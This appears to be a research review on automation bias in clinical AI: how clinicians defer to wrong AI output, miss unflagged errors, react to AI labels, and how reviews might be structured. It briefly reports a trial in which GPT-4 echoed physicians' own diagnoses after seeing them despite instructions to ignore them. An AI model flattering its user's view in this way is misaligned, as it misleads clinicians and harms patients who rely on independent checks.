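| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that this group had only five members, so its figure is the least certain of the three. Dratsch and colleagues also found that inexperienced radiologists were the most easily persuaded to choose too high a category, an error that can send a healthy patient for further tests.

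Like the Qazi trial, the experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones. The radiologists did not read the mammograms unaided, so the correct suggestions may have raised their results to around 80%. A radiologist can also choose the wrong BI-RADS category without missing a cancer. The experiment is strong evidence that radiologists can defer to a wrong suggestion, but its percentages don't predict how many cancers they would miss in a clinic.

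### Biased predictions and visual explanations

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, studied 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Two of the nine came without AI input, to establish a baseline for how clinicians performed on their own (Physician's Weekly, 2023).

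In other cases the clinicians saw predictions from either a standard AI model or a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, which was an image highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

Clinicians were 2.9 percentage points more accurate with the standard model than they were unaided, and 4.4 points more accurate when the model also gave explanations, according to Healthcare Dive. With the biased model, they were 11.3 points less accurate than they were unaided, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

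Explanations barely reduced the harm. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy still fell by about nine points. Yet some explanations exposed the fault by highlighting, for example, low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to whether a patient has pneumonia. Clinicians who understood the highlighting had good reason to reject the prediction, but many may not have known how to read it.

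Written explanations may be no safer. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which an LLM's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

Jabbour's figures also give a rough estimate of how good a model has to be. Without explanations, a biased prediction lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as a standard one raised it, so the model would improve accuracy overall only if fewer than about one in five predictions were biased. This estimate treats all diagnostic errors as equally serious, which they are not, but it shows how a usually helpful model can be worth using even if reviewers are poor at catching its mistakes.

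### Correct judgments that pathologists reversed

A reviewer who gives a wrong answer after seeing wrong AI output might have given the same answer alone, so researchers need to know what the reviewer thought beforehand. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then again two weeks later with AI estimates on the screen. The estimates came from a working AI system, with no errors added by the researchers. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

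The percentage of tumour cells matters because a genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to give a reliable result. The researchers set the threshold at 25% and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. They counted automation bias only when an expert's unaided answer was correct and became wrong after the expert saw a wrong AI estimate.

The experts made 560 judgments with AI. In 67 of these, they crossed the threshold to agree with the AI, 29 times correctly and 38 times wrongly. The 38 wrong changes are about 7% of the judgments, within the range of 6% to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues cite from earlier medical studies.

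The AI still made the estimates more accurate on average. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. The AI could bring an estimate closer to the truth without moving it across the threshold, for example when an expert corrected 70% to 55%. The benefit therefore depends on how the estimates are used, and a laboratory that cared only whether a sample passed the threshold would have lost slightly more than it gained from those 67 changes.

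The 7% figure could be too high or too low as a measure of automation bias. No group repeated the task without AI, and an expert who estimates 24% one day may well estimate 27% two weeks later, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. But the 560 judgments include many in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so a wrong AI estimate could not have reversed a correct answer. The rate would have been higher if the researchers had excluded these judgments.

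Half of the judgments had a 10-second countdown. Reversals were equally common with and without it, at 19 in 280 judgments each, but time pressure seemed to make them worse. The wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, though with so few cases the difference could be chance. Rosbach and colleagues also acknowledge that a countdown may not reproduce the pressure in a real laboratory, which usually comes from the number of cases waiting. The equal counts are therefore weak evidence that hurried reviewers catch as many errors as unhurried ones.

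### Measuring how far advice moves a judgment

Counting reversals misses smaller shifts. To capture those, researchers often use a measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60%, and settles on 50%, they have moved 30 of the 40 points toward the AI, so the weight of advice is 30/40, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the reviewer ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. A negative value means they moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 means they went past it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the formula then divides by zero.

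Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the expert moved by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining to the AI estimate. In the example this is 30/(30 + 10), again 0.75. But the variant ignores direction. If the pathologist had moved away from the AI estimate, from 20% to 10%, the original formula would give −0.25, while the variant would give 0.17, which looks like mild acceptance.

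The experts' average on this variant was 0.51. It was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A separate statistical model gave a similar result, with a weight of 0.55 on the expert's own earlier estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. The AI had more influence than advice usually does. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way toward advice, although general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk averaged 0.54.

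Experts who had more experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident when using the AI relied on it more. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when experts had the AI's help. A reviewer's confidence after seeing the AI's output is therefore poor evidence that they have checked it.

The researchers interpret the shift toward the AI as anchoring, which they measured separately from automation bias. An expert who moved from a correct estimate of 30% to 50% after seeing an AI estimate of 60% would show strong anchoring, but the change would not count toward the 7% because both of the expert's estimates are above the threshold.

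A high weight of advice is not necessarily a mistake. In the worked example, moving to 50% was wise if the true figure was 55% but harmful if it was 20%. Moving halfway is sensible when an adviser is about as accurate as the reviewer and makes different mistakes, so the average of 0.51 does not by itself prove a bias. An additional analysis in the same study is better evidence of one, because it found that the experts still moved toward poor AI estimates, though they gave them less weight than good ones.

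### When the AI flags nothing

Omission errors are harder to study because the AI has to miss something that a reviewer could have found. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme read the same 60 mammograms twice, six weeks apart. The readers worked alone the first time and with a commercial AI product the second time, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers chose the mammograms so that the AI missed a cancer in 14 of them and raised a false alarm in another 14.

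Reading alone, the typical reader found 71% of the cancers the AI missed, or about ten of the 14. With the AI, the figure fell to 39%, or five or six. These readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The result supports Karraz and Shahin's hypothesis that clinicians take the absence of a flag as reassurance.

Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers attribute the misses to reduced search. On these mammograms, the readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. That change is small compared with the fall in detection, so reduced search may be only part of the explanation. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

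Surprisingly, readers correctly cleared 39% of these healthy mammograms when they saw the AI's false marks, compared with 21% when working alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one example in which the AI gave its marks suspicion scores of 35% or less. Six of the ten readers marked that mammogram as suspicious when working alone, but two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

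Taib and colleagues included far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see, and the readers, who had limited experience with such software, always worked without AI first. The fall from 71% to 39% applies only to cancers that the AI misses, which may be few. A screening programme can still find more cancers overall with AI, even if radiologists miss some by relying on it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in MASAI, a randomized Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists.

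Reviewers would not have that margin with a worse product. The same review describes an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had adopted. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. A nurse who was reassured by the lack of an alert would often have been wrong, and could not easily have discovered this from one ward's patients.

### Rejecting correct advice

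Clinicians can also fail to benefit from correct AI advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so physicians would probably have done better by copying its answers than by using it as an aid.

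The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little, so it does not prove that they wrongly overrode the model. Some may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. Others may have asked the model poor questions and never seen a correct answer to override.

Qazi's earlier trial found a gain of 28 points from similar help. Its physicians had all completed the AI course, and they scored far lower without AI than Goh's did, which left more room for improvement. *AI Consilium* reports that, across studies, clinicians with an LLM do better on average than those without one, but the size of the gain varies with the model, the cases and the study design.

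The pathologists in Rosbach's study seemed reluctant to accept AI estimates that contradicted their own, whether the AI was right or wrong, but they still abandoned 38 correct judgments. The same group of reviewers can therefore trust AI too much in some cases and too little in others, and making them more suspicious may reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

Poor software can also lead clinicians to override correct recommendations. Only 12% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were correct, so a nurse who learned to dismiss them automatically would usually be right, but would also dismiss every correct warning.

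### Why the measured rates differ so much

Much of the variation comes from arithmetic. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists' diagnosis matched the wrong output in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Only 12 were changes from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. The same trial can therefore yield very different rates:

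| What counts as a miss | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis became wrong, among all assisted readings | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |
| Correct diagnosis became wrong, among readings with wrong AI output | 12 of 120 | 10% |
| Final diagnosis matched the AI, among readings with wrong AI output | 93 of 120 | 78% |

The lowest figure suits a department that wants to estimate the overall harm from a system this accurate. The 10% and 78% figures are more useful for judging reviewers, because they measure what reviewers do when the AI is wrong. Even the 10% makes reviewers look better than they were, because it counts all 120 readings, and in most of those they had no correct diagnosis to abandon. They had been right unaided in at most 39 readings, and they abandoned the correct diagnosis in 12 of those, or at least 31%.

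Some definitions of over-reliance don't measure whether clinicians accept wrong AI outputs. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had physicians rank the outputs of three AI models and counted over-reliance whenever a wrong output came first. If all three outputs were wrong, the physician would be counted as over-relying even if they would never have acted on any of them.

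The measured loss also depends on the baseline. Jabbour and colleagues found a loss of 11.3 points when they compared work aided by biased predictions with unaided work. If they had used work aided by the standard model as the baseline, as the Qazi trial in effect did, the loss would have been 14.2 points with no change in anyone's behaviour.

#### The task and the reviewer's expertise

Some AI output is easier to check than others. A radiologist can judge a marked spot on an X-ray within seconds, but a physician checking a proposed diagnosis for a complicated patient may have to do nearly all the work of making the diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that this difference may explain why AI has helped more in image screening than in open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea. Hard cases also make reviewers and AI systems err together. The 81 lung readings in which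 the pathologist was wrong both with and without AI may have involved hard samples.

Expertise protected reviewers in the experiments by Dratsch and Rosbach, but it doesn't always. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an older study of computer-aided detection in which the software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the weakest readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best. An average across all readers would have hidden this difference. The best readers find more cancers unaided, so deferring to software can lower their sensitivity more.

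Many studies do not describe their participants or tasks well enough to show how often reviewers miss AI errors. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of people working with AI and found that some reported automation bias while others found little or none. They attribute the disagreement to vague task descriptions, a lack of realistic context and too little testing with intended users.

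Physicians who saw an LLM's answer before forming their own opinion deferred to it more, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

#### Incentives and planted errors

Participants in experiments may check less carefully than they would at work, because no patient depends on their answers. Dratsch told RSNA that feeling accountable for a decision can reduce automation bias. But participants don't face the time pressure of a real department, which could make reviewers there less careful than the experiments suggest.

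Accountability can also discourage overrides. A radiologist may hesitate to contradict an AI result if it stays on file and a lawyer could later find it. Bernstein and colleagues allowed for this in their X-ray experiment by telling radiologists in one condition that nobody would save the AI results.

The number and type of planted errors also affect how often reviewers miss them. Qazi's team planted errors in half of the cases and Dratsch's in 30% of the test mammograms, while the AI in the lung trial was wrong in about 2% of readings. Frequent errors, especially obvious ones, may make participants more alert. Subtle errors are harder to catch, and researchers who deliberately choose them may make the test harder than ordinary practice.

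Rare errors could be the most dangerous, because a reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct results has little reason to expect a wrong one. The radiologist Paola Clauser warned in an editorial on the Taib study, quoted by Hall, that even experienced colleagues used to a reliable system might miss a change in its performance after a software update. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had seen only ten correct suggestions before the errors began.

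## Whether knowing that AI was used changes the review

Evidence that wrong advice can mislead clinicians does not show whether labeling the advice "AI" strengthens or weakens the effect. Testing this requires giving clinicians identical advice and varying only its stated source, which neither Qazi's trial nor Dratsch's mammogram experiment did. Hospitals need the answer when deciding what to tell staff, because removing the label would help only if the label itself causes deference.

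### The same advice under two labels

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran a direct test with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Such physicians often read chest X-rays but have less training in it than radiologists. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short history and a suggested diagnosis, which was correct for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

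Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as coming from AI. The other physicians' ratings did not differ reliably. The label did not reliably affect either group's diagnoses, but wrong advice made them much less accurate under both labels. Radiologists performed about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Of the two cases that came with wrong advice, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both.

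The radiologists thought less of the AI's advice but seem to have relied on it as much as on a colleague's. A hospital that surveys its staff and finds them sceptical of AI cannot conclude that they check its output. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of earlier research, found a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour. Experts trusted AI less than non-experts did, or found it less helpful, in four of the five studies that measured attitudes. But seven of the 11 studies that measured behaviour found no clear link between expertise and following the AI's advice.

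Gaube's experiment had no group without advice, so some participants might have made the same mistakes alone. It could also have missed a small effect of the label.

The same team's follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested 223 physicians on the same X-rays but gave them only correct advice. A label attributed the advice to either "CHEST-AI" or "Dr. S. Johnson" and described each as performing on par with experts. In half the cases, arrows on the X-ray showed which area had determined the diagnosis. The arrows improved the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7%, while the radiologists' gain of 3.4% could have been chance.

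Physicians in the follow-up rated AI and human advice almost equally, and across both groups they were more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from AI. They gave their diagnosis by saying how far they agreed with the advice, which was always right, so more agreement counted as more accuracy. The result therefore doesn't show that the label improved their judgment. It may only have made them more willing to follow the advice, which would have been harmful if the advice had been wrong.

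The two experiments also suggest that the label's effect depends on what clinicians have seen the tool do. Physicians gave correct AI advice an average rating of 4.96 in the first experiment, where some of the other advice was wrong, and 5.28 in the second, where none was. Their ratings of correct human advice hardly changed (5.28 and 5.26). The researchers think physicians forgive an AI's errors less readily than a person's. That is plausible, but the experiments took place two years apart with different participants.

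### Experiments in which the label changed the outcome

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) found that telling radiologists whether a first reading came from AI or a human could help them correct its errors. Four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either a commercial AI product or one of five other radiologists, and the marks appeared as the same kind of box in both cases. The researchers decided at random whether to tell the second reader which it was. Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of readings when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not.

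The paper's abstract attributes this gain to knowing that the first reader was AI, while its results section attributes it to knowing the source, whether AI or human. The abstract is probably right, because the reported test statistic fits a comparison of two groups of 440 readings, and there were about that many AI-first readings with disclosure and about that many without.

Most of the benefit probably came from dismissing false alarms. Across the whole experiment, second readers corrected 213 first-reader errors, of which 193 were false alarms and 20 were missed cancers. All four second readers had seen a summary of the AI's performance and common failures beforehand. Learning that AI had read a mammogram may have helped them because they already knew what kinds of mistake to expect.

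Sossavi and colleagues also found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after a wrong AI reading as after a wrong human one. That figure includes readings in which the second reader did not know the source, so it does not isolate the effect of the label. The AI's mistakes, such as marking harmless calcium deposits, may have been easier to recognize. Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, seven when they knew the source and six when they did not, so the label doesn't seem to explain these wrongful overrides either.

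A larger experiment outside medicine found that the AI label could increase deference. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a score of 5 out of 10, and told them the score came from either an AI system or a colleague. A checklist showed which answers were correct. When the work deserved 8, the teachers' own marks were 22% further from the correct mark under the AI label than under the colleague label, after statistical adjustment. When the work deserved 2, the label made no reliable difference.

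The checklist made the right mark easy to work out, so the experiment mainly measured teachers' reluctance to overrule a score they could see was wrong. Clinicians may feel a similar reluctance, but nobody has shown that they defer more to AI when it errs in one direction than in the other.

Labelling advice as AI can also slow people's decisions without changing them. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), 46 members of the public judged whether X-rays showed a fracture. They responded about 90 milliseconds more slowly to advice labelled as AI than to advice attributed to other participants, but agreed with both about equally often.

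### Doctors who trusted a classification over their patients' results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), published in *PLOS Digital Health* in July, seems to show doctors trusting AI over the evidence in front of them. The researchers recruited 223 physicians for two experiments with a fictitious disease and drug. They told the physicians that an AI system had classified each of 60 patients as highly or "lowly" sensitive to the drug. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

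The classification was wrong because the drug was equally effective in both groups. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
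| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, physicians estimated the drug's effectiveness almost perfectly for "lowly sensitive" patients but overestimated it for the others. In the second, they believed that a useless drug worked in both groups, especially the one the AI had favoured.

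The physicians' own treatment choices made these mistakes hard to discover. A typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only about three untreated for comparison. In the second, most treated patients recovered, so the treatment seemed to work unless the physician noticed that untreated patients recovered just as often. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) wrongly says that the doctors saw evidence that their patients had not healed.

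DHInsights also calls the doctors' behaviour "professional laziness", which is unfair. They knew nothing about the disease except the classification and the outcomes they saw, and doctors usually have good reason to follow an established classification. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following it could have been a sensible response to uncertainty, though they argue the recovery rates should still have changed the doctors' view of the drug.

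The study cannot isolate the effect of the AI label because every physician heard that the classification came from AI. No comparison group heard that it came from a laboratory test or a panel of specialists. Members of the public made the same mistakes in the team's earlier version of the task, which did not attribute the classification to AI, so the label may have contributed little. In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI was more reliable, or liked AI more in general, were not significantly more influenced by it. The study is good evidence that doctors can keep trusting a wrong classification despite contrary results, but not that they trusted it because it came from AI.

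### The same label, different reviewers

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Every screen gave the figure "according to the AI", so this experiment does not isolate the effect of the label either, but it does show how differently people can respond to the same label. Some participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week before the task. The more sceptical among them caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct figures.

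The researchers required half of the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This extra work made them reject fewer figures, whether wrong or correct. Their accuracy was slightly higher as a result (68% compared with 66%), but the gain disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The net effect could be worse in a hospital, where missing a wrong drug dose usually matters more than questioning a correct one. Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference.

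Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. They always knew that the figure came from AI, so the label did not make up for missing knowledge of the rules.

### Should the reviewer know?

The main argument for telling reviewers whether AI was used is that AI and people make different mistakes. In Sossavi's experiment, seven of the eight cancers that the AI missed appeared as masses, while the human first readers also missed several subtle asymmetries. These numbers are small, but a second reader who knows whether the first reader was AI or human could use such differences to decide where to look harder.

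Knowing whether a result came from AI also helps a reviewer work out what still needs checking. When a colleague writes "chest clear", a radiologist can assume that a trained person looked at the whole image. When nodule software leaves an X-ray unmarked, it has only found no nodule, and other problems, such as a broken rib, may not have been checked for. A reviewer who mistakes the software's result for a colleague's opinion may skip the parts of the image that no one has read.

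The main argument against disclosure is that it may invite deference, as it did among the Greek teachers. It may also invite unjustified distrust, and patients lose the benefit of sound advice if clinicians reject it because of its label. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathic when it was labeled as coming from AI. Attributing it to a human working with AI did not improve the ratings. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 mental health clinicians rated psychological advice from AI at least as highly as advice from experts when they did not know who had written it.

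These risks don't justify hiding the source. Gaube's participants also followed wrong advice when it was labeled as human, so hiding the source would leave most of the problem in place. It would also keep reviewers from using what they know about the tool. The direct evidence that disclosure helps clinicians comes mainly from the four radiologists in Sossavi's study, so a hospital should not expect a large gain from the label alone.

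### AI embedded in record software without notice

Suppose a hospital's record software adds an AI-generated entry, "low risk of deterioration", in the same format as entries by staff. A nurse starting a shift might assume that a colleague had examined the patient, when the software had calculated the risk from six-hour-old blood pressure readings. If the nurse knew this, the obvious response would be to measure the blood pressure again.

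Undisclosed AI use can also make one opinion look like two. If another AI tool drafts the doctor's note from the same record, it may repeat the low risk level. The doctor and a colleague would then seem to the nurse to agree, although neither had made an independent assessment.

Clinicians cannot count on recognizing AI text by its style. In a test described in *MedCaseAgent* (2026), 32 experienced clinicians each saw five pairs of case reports, each with one published report and one written by AI. Most clinicians identified the AI report in three or fewer of the five pairs, and someone guessing at random would score in that range about 81% of the time. The test was short, but it gives no reason to think that expertise makes AI text easy to spot, and a one-line risk level offers far fewer clues than a case report.

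Sossavi and colleagues came closest to testing this situation when they concealed the source of the first reading, and second readers corrected fewer errors in those cases. But those radiologists knew that AI might have done the first reading. A nurse who doesn't know that the record software contains AI has no reason to consider that possibility, so the effect on a ward could be larger.

Hidden AI also undermines the legal safeguards. A Texas physician has a duty to review AI-created records but cannot knowingly comply if the software does not identify them. In California, the documents that SB 503 requires developers to give hospitals don't help a nurse who doesn't know the tool exists.

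### What a useful label says

A reviewer who sees only the label "AI-generated" knows to be careful but not what to watch for. A useful label states the output's source, intended use, known weaknesses and accuracy on similar patients. Physicians interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* wanted much the same information, including error rates and whether the training data were representative.

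The label should give the tool's name and version, since an update can change its performance, and show whether a clinician has already checked the output. For a risk score, it should also give the time of the latest data. The intended use should specify both the patients and the clinical question the tool is meant for, because a tool tested on adults may not work for children, and one that looks for nodules does not rule out other disease.

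Descriptions of the AI's weaknesses need to be specific enough to act on. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023) used descriptions such as "The AI confuses glaciers and clouds 80% of the time" in a task with satellite images. For chest X-rays, a description might be that the software often misses faint nodules. One radiologist in the prostate cancer study complained that software never admits it doesn't know, so the label should also indicate when important information was missing.

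A single accuracy figure can mislead. Karraz and Shahin's hypothetical nodule software finds 95% of nodules, but in the earlier example about five in six of its flags are false alarms. A radiologist needs to know how often the software misses a nodule and how often its flags are wrong, preferably measured in patients like those the department sees.

The wording of a warning about AI error may matter too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), students classified fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI. On the samples that the AI got wrong, the error rate was 29% among students who knew nothing about its accuracy, 20% among those told that it was 80% correct, and 13% among those told that it was 20% wrong. Only the difference between 29% and 13% was reliable, and only in the later part of the AI-assisted task. Stating the error rate is therefore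 a reasonable choice, though the experiment did not show that it works better than stating the accuracy.

A label for the imaginary nodule software might read:

> This AI result is from nodule software, version 3.1. A clinician has not yet reviewed it. The software checks adult chest X-rays only for lung nodules, and it often misses faint ones. In this hospital's patients, it missed 1 in 20 nodules, and 5 in 6 of its flags were false alarms.

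If the hospital has no figures for its own patients, the label should state this instead of giving the developer's figures. The label should also appear on X-rays that the software leaves unmarked, since those need checking too.

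## How to review a recommendation, step by step

Even when a label describes what a tool is for and where it tends to fail, the reviewer still has to check the recommendation. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) divides this work into what clinicians do before, during and after using an AI tool. Before use, they examine the evidence for the tool, its intended use and its risks, and prepare to explain it to patients. During use, they check each output against the patient's circumstances and correct any errors, ideally before the consultation ends. Afterwards, they label records that AI helped to create, watch for changes in the tool's performance, and report harm and near misses.

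The Commission tells clinicians to evaluate outputs critically but gives little detail on how. The eight steps below are more specific. Researchers have tested some of them separately, but apparently not the whole sequence.

| Step | Sign that the reviewer skipped it |
|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that the tool suits this patient and question | The reviewer cannot say what the tool looks for, or in whom |
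| 2. Note a provisional judgment | The reviewer cannot say what they would have done without the AI |
| 3. Check the data the AI used | The reviewer does not know how old the data are or what was missing |
| 4. Test the main claims against the record and a trusted source | The only support for the decision is the AI's own explanation |
| 5. Look for what the AI left out | The reviewer corrected some wording but added nothing, even where the plan has obvious gaps |
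| 6. Accept, change or reject | The reviewer closed the alert or signed the draft without deciding what to do for the patient |
| 7. Record the reason | The note says "AI output reviewed" and mentions no fact about the patient |
| 8. Report errors | Colleagues keep meeting the same mistake and nobody has reported it |

These signs are clues and don't prove that a review was poor. A reviewer may add nothing to a plan because it was complete.

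### Before reading the answer

A generally accurate tool can still be wrong for a particular patient. The Commission's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) asks clinicians to confirm, each time they use image software, that it is intended for that kind of patient and part of the body. The version matters too. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that 95 US health care organisations were using the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the first. The second version performed better at all four health systems they studied. A nurse who changes hospitals could therefore receive alerts that look the same but are less reliable.

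Updates can also give a tool new functions without the clinician noticing. The Commission's example is a program that writes notes from recorded consultations and begins adding recommended tests to its summaries. In Australia, that addition makes the program a medical device. A clinician who sees a new kind of output should ask the employer whether anyone has approved that use. If the tool doesn't suit the patient or the question, the clinician assesses the patient without it.

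The provisional judgment can be one line giving the most likely diagnosis or preferred action, the main alternative, and what would change the reviewer's mind. For a patient with a cough, it might read "probably viral, pneumonia possible, antibiotics only if the X-ray shows pneumonia". The reviewer can then compare this note with the AI's answer. If the final decision differs from the note, the reviewer can see that the AI changed their judgment and ask whether its answer gave a good reason to.

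Forming an independent opinion first does not by itself stop clinicians from deferring to the AI. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment had judged every image alone two weeks earlier, and they still abandoned 38 correct judgments. People forget estimates over two weeks, so a written note of the opinion, kept in view during the review, may work better, though the experiment did not test this.

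### Whether to see the AI's answer first or second

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. Seventy US physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the model to compare its opinion with the physician's and point out disagreements. One group saw the AI's answer before writing their own. The other group first answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answer into the system, and could revise their answer after reading the AI's response.

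The physicians who saw the AI second averaged 75% before they saw it and 82% afterwards. Those who saw it first averaged 85%. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most directly, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a difference that is unlikely to be chance.

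This result seems to favour seeing the AI first, perhaps because physicians who did so moved further toward its answer. The AI alone averaged 87%, so moving toward its answer usually improved a physician's score. The trial therefore shows how the order affects average scores when the AI is usually better than the physician. Because the researchers planted no errors, it doesn't show which order helps physicians catch the AI's mistakes.

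When physicians record their own decision before seeing the AI's answer, the AI's influence can at least be measured. In the group that did this, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after the physician saw the AI's answer and fell in 8%. The same figures can't be calculated for the AI-first group, because those physicians never recorded what they would have decided alone.

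The trial also found that the AI was more likely to repeat a physician's diagnoses after seeing them. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen the physician's answer, compared with 3% when it had not, even though the researchers had told it to disregard that answer. If a physician types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?", the AI's agreement may be very weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

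Reviewers can avoid both kinds of anchoring by writing down their judgment outside the chat and giving the AI only the facts of the case. Once it has answered, they can show it their own view and ask for criticism. The trial did not test this arrangement.

#### When a first judgment is worth the time

Physicians who saw the AI second took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds. At 92 extra seconds per case, a physician with 20 similarly complicated cases a day would spend about half an hour more on them.

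That time is well spent when a mistake could seriously harm the patient and the reviewer already has enough information to form a view. Reading an X-ray, choosing between diagnoses and starting a risky drug usually meet both conditions. Patients may also value an independent first assessment. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician looked at its output only after assessing the case independently.

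Forming a judgment before seeing the AI output is impractical when that output is what draws attention to the patient. The Epic model recalculates every patient's sepsis score every 15 minutes, and no nurse could assess every patient that often. The nurse can instead examine the patient before opening the alert's explanation. In an emergency, the clinician gives urgent treatment before writing any note.

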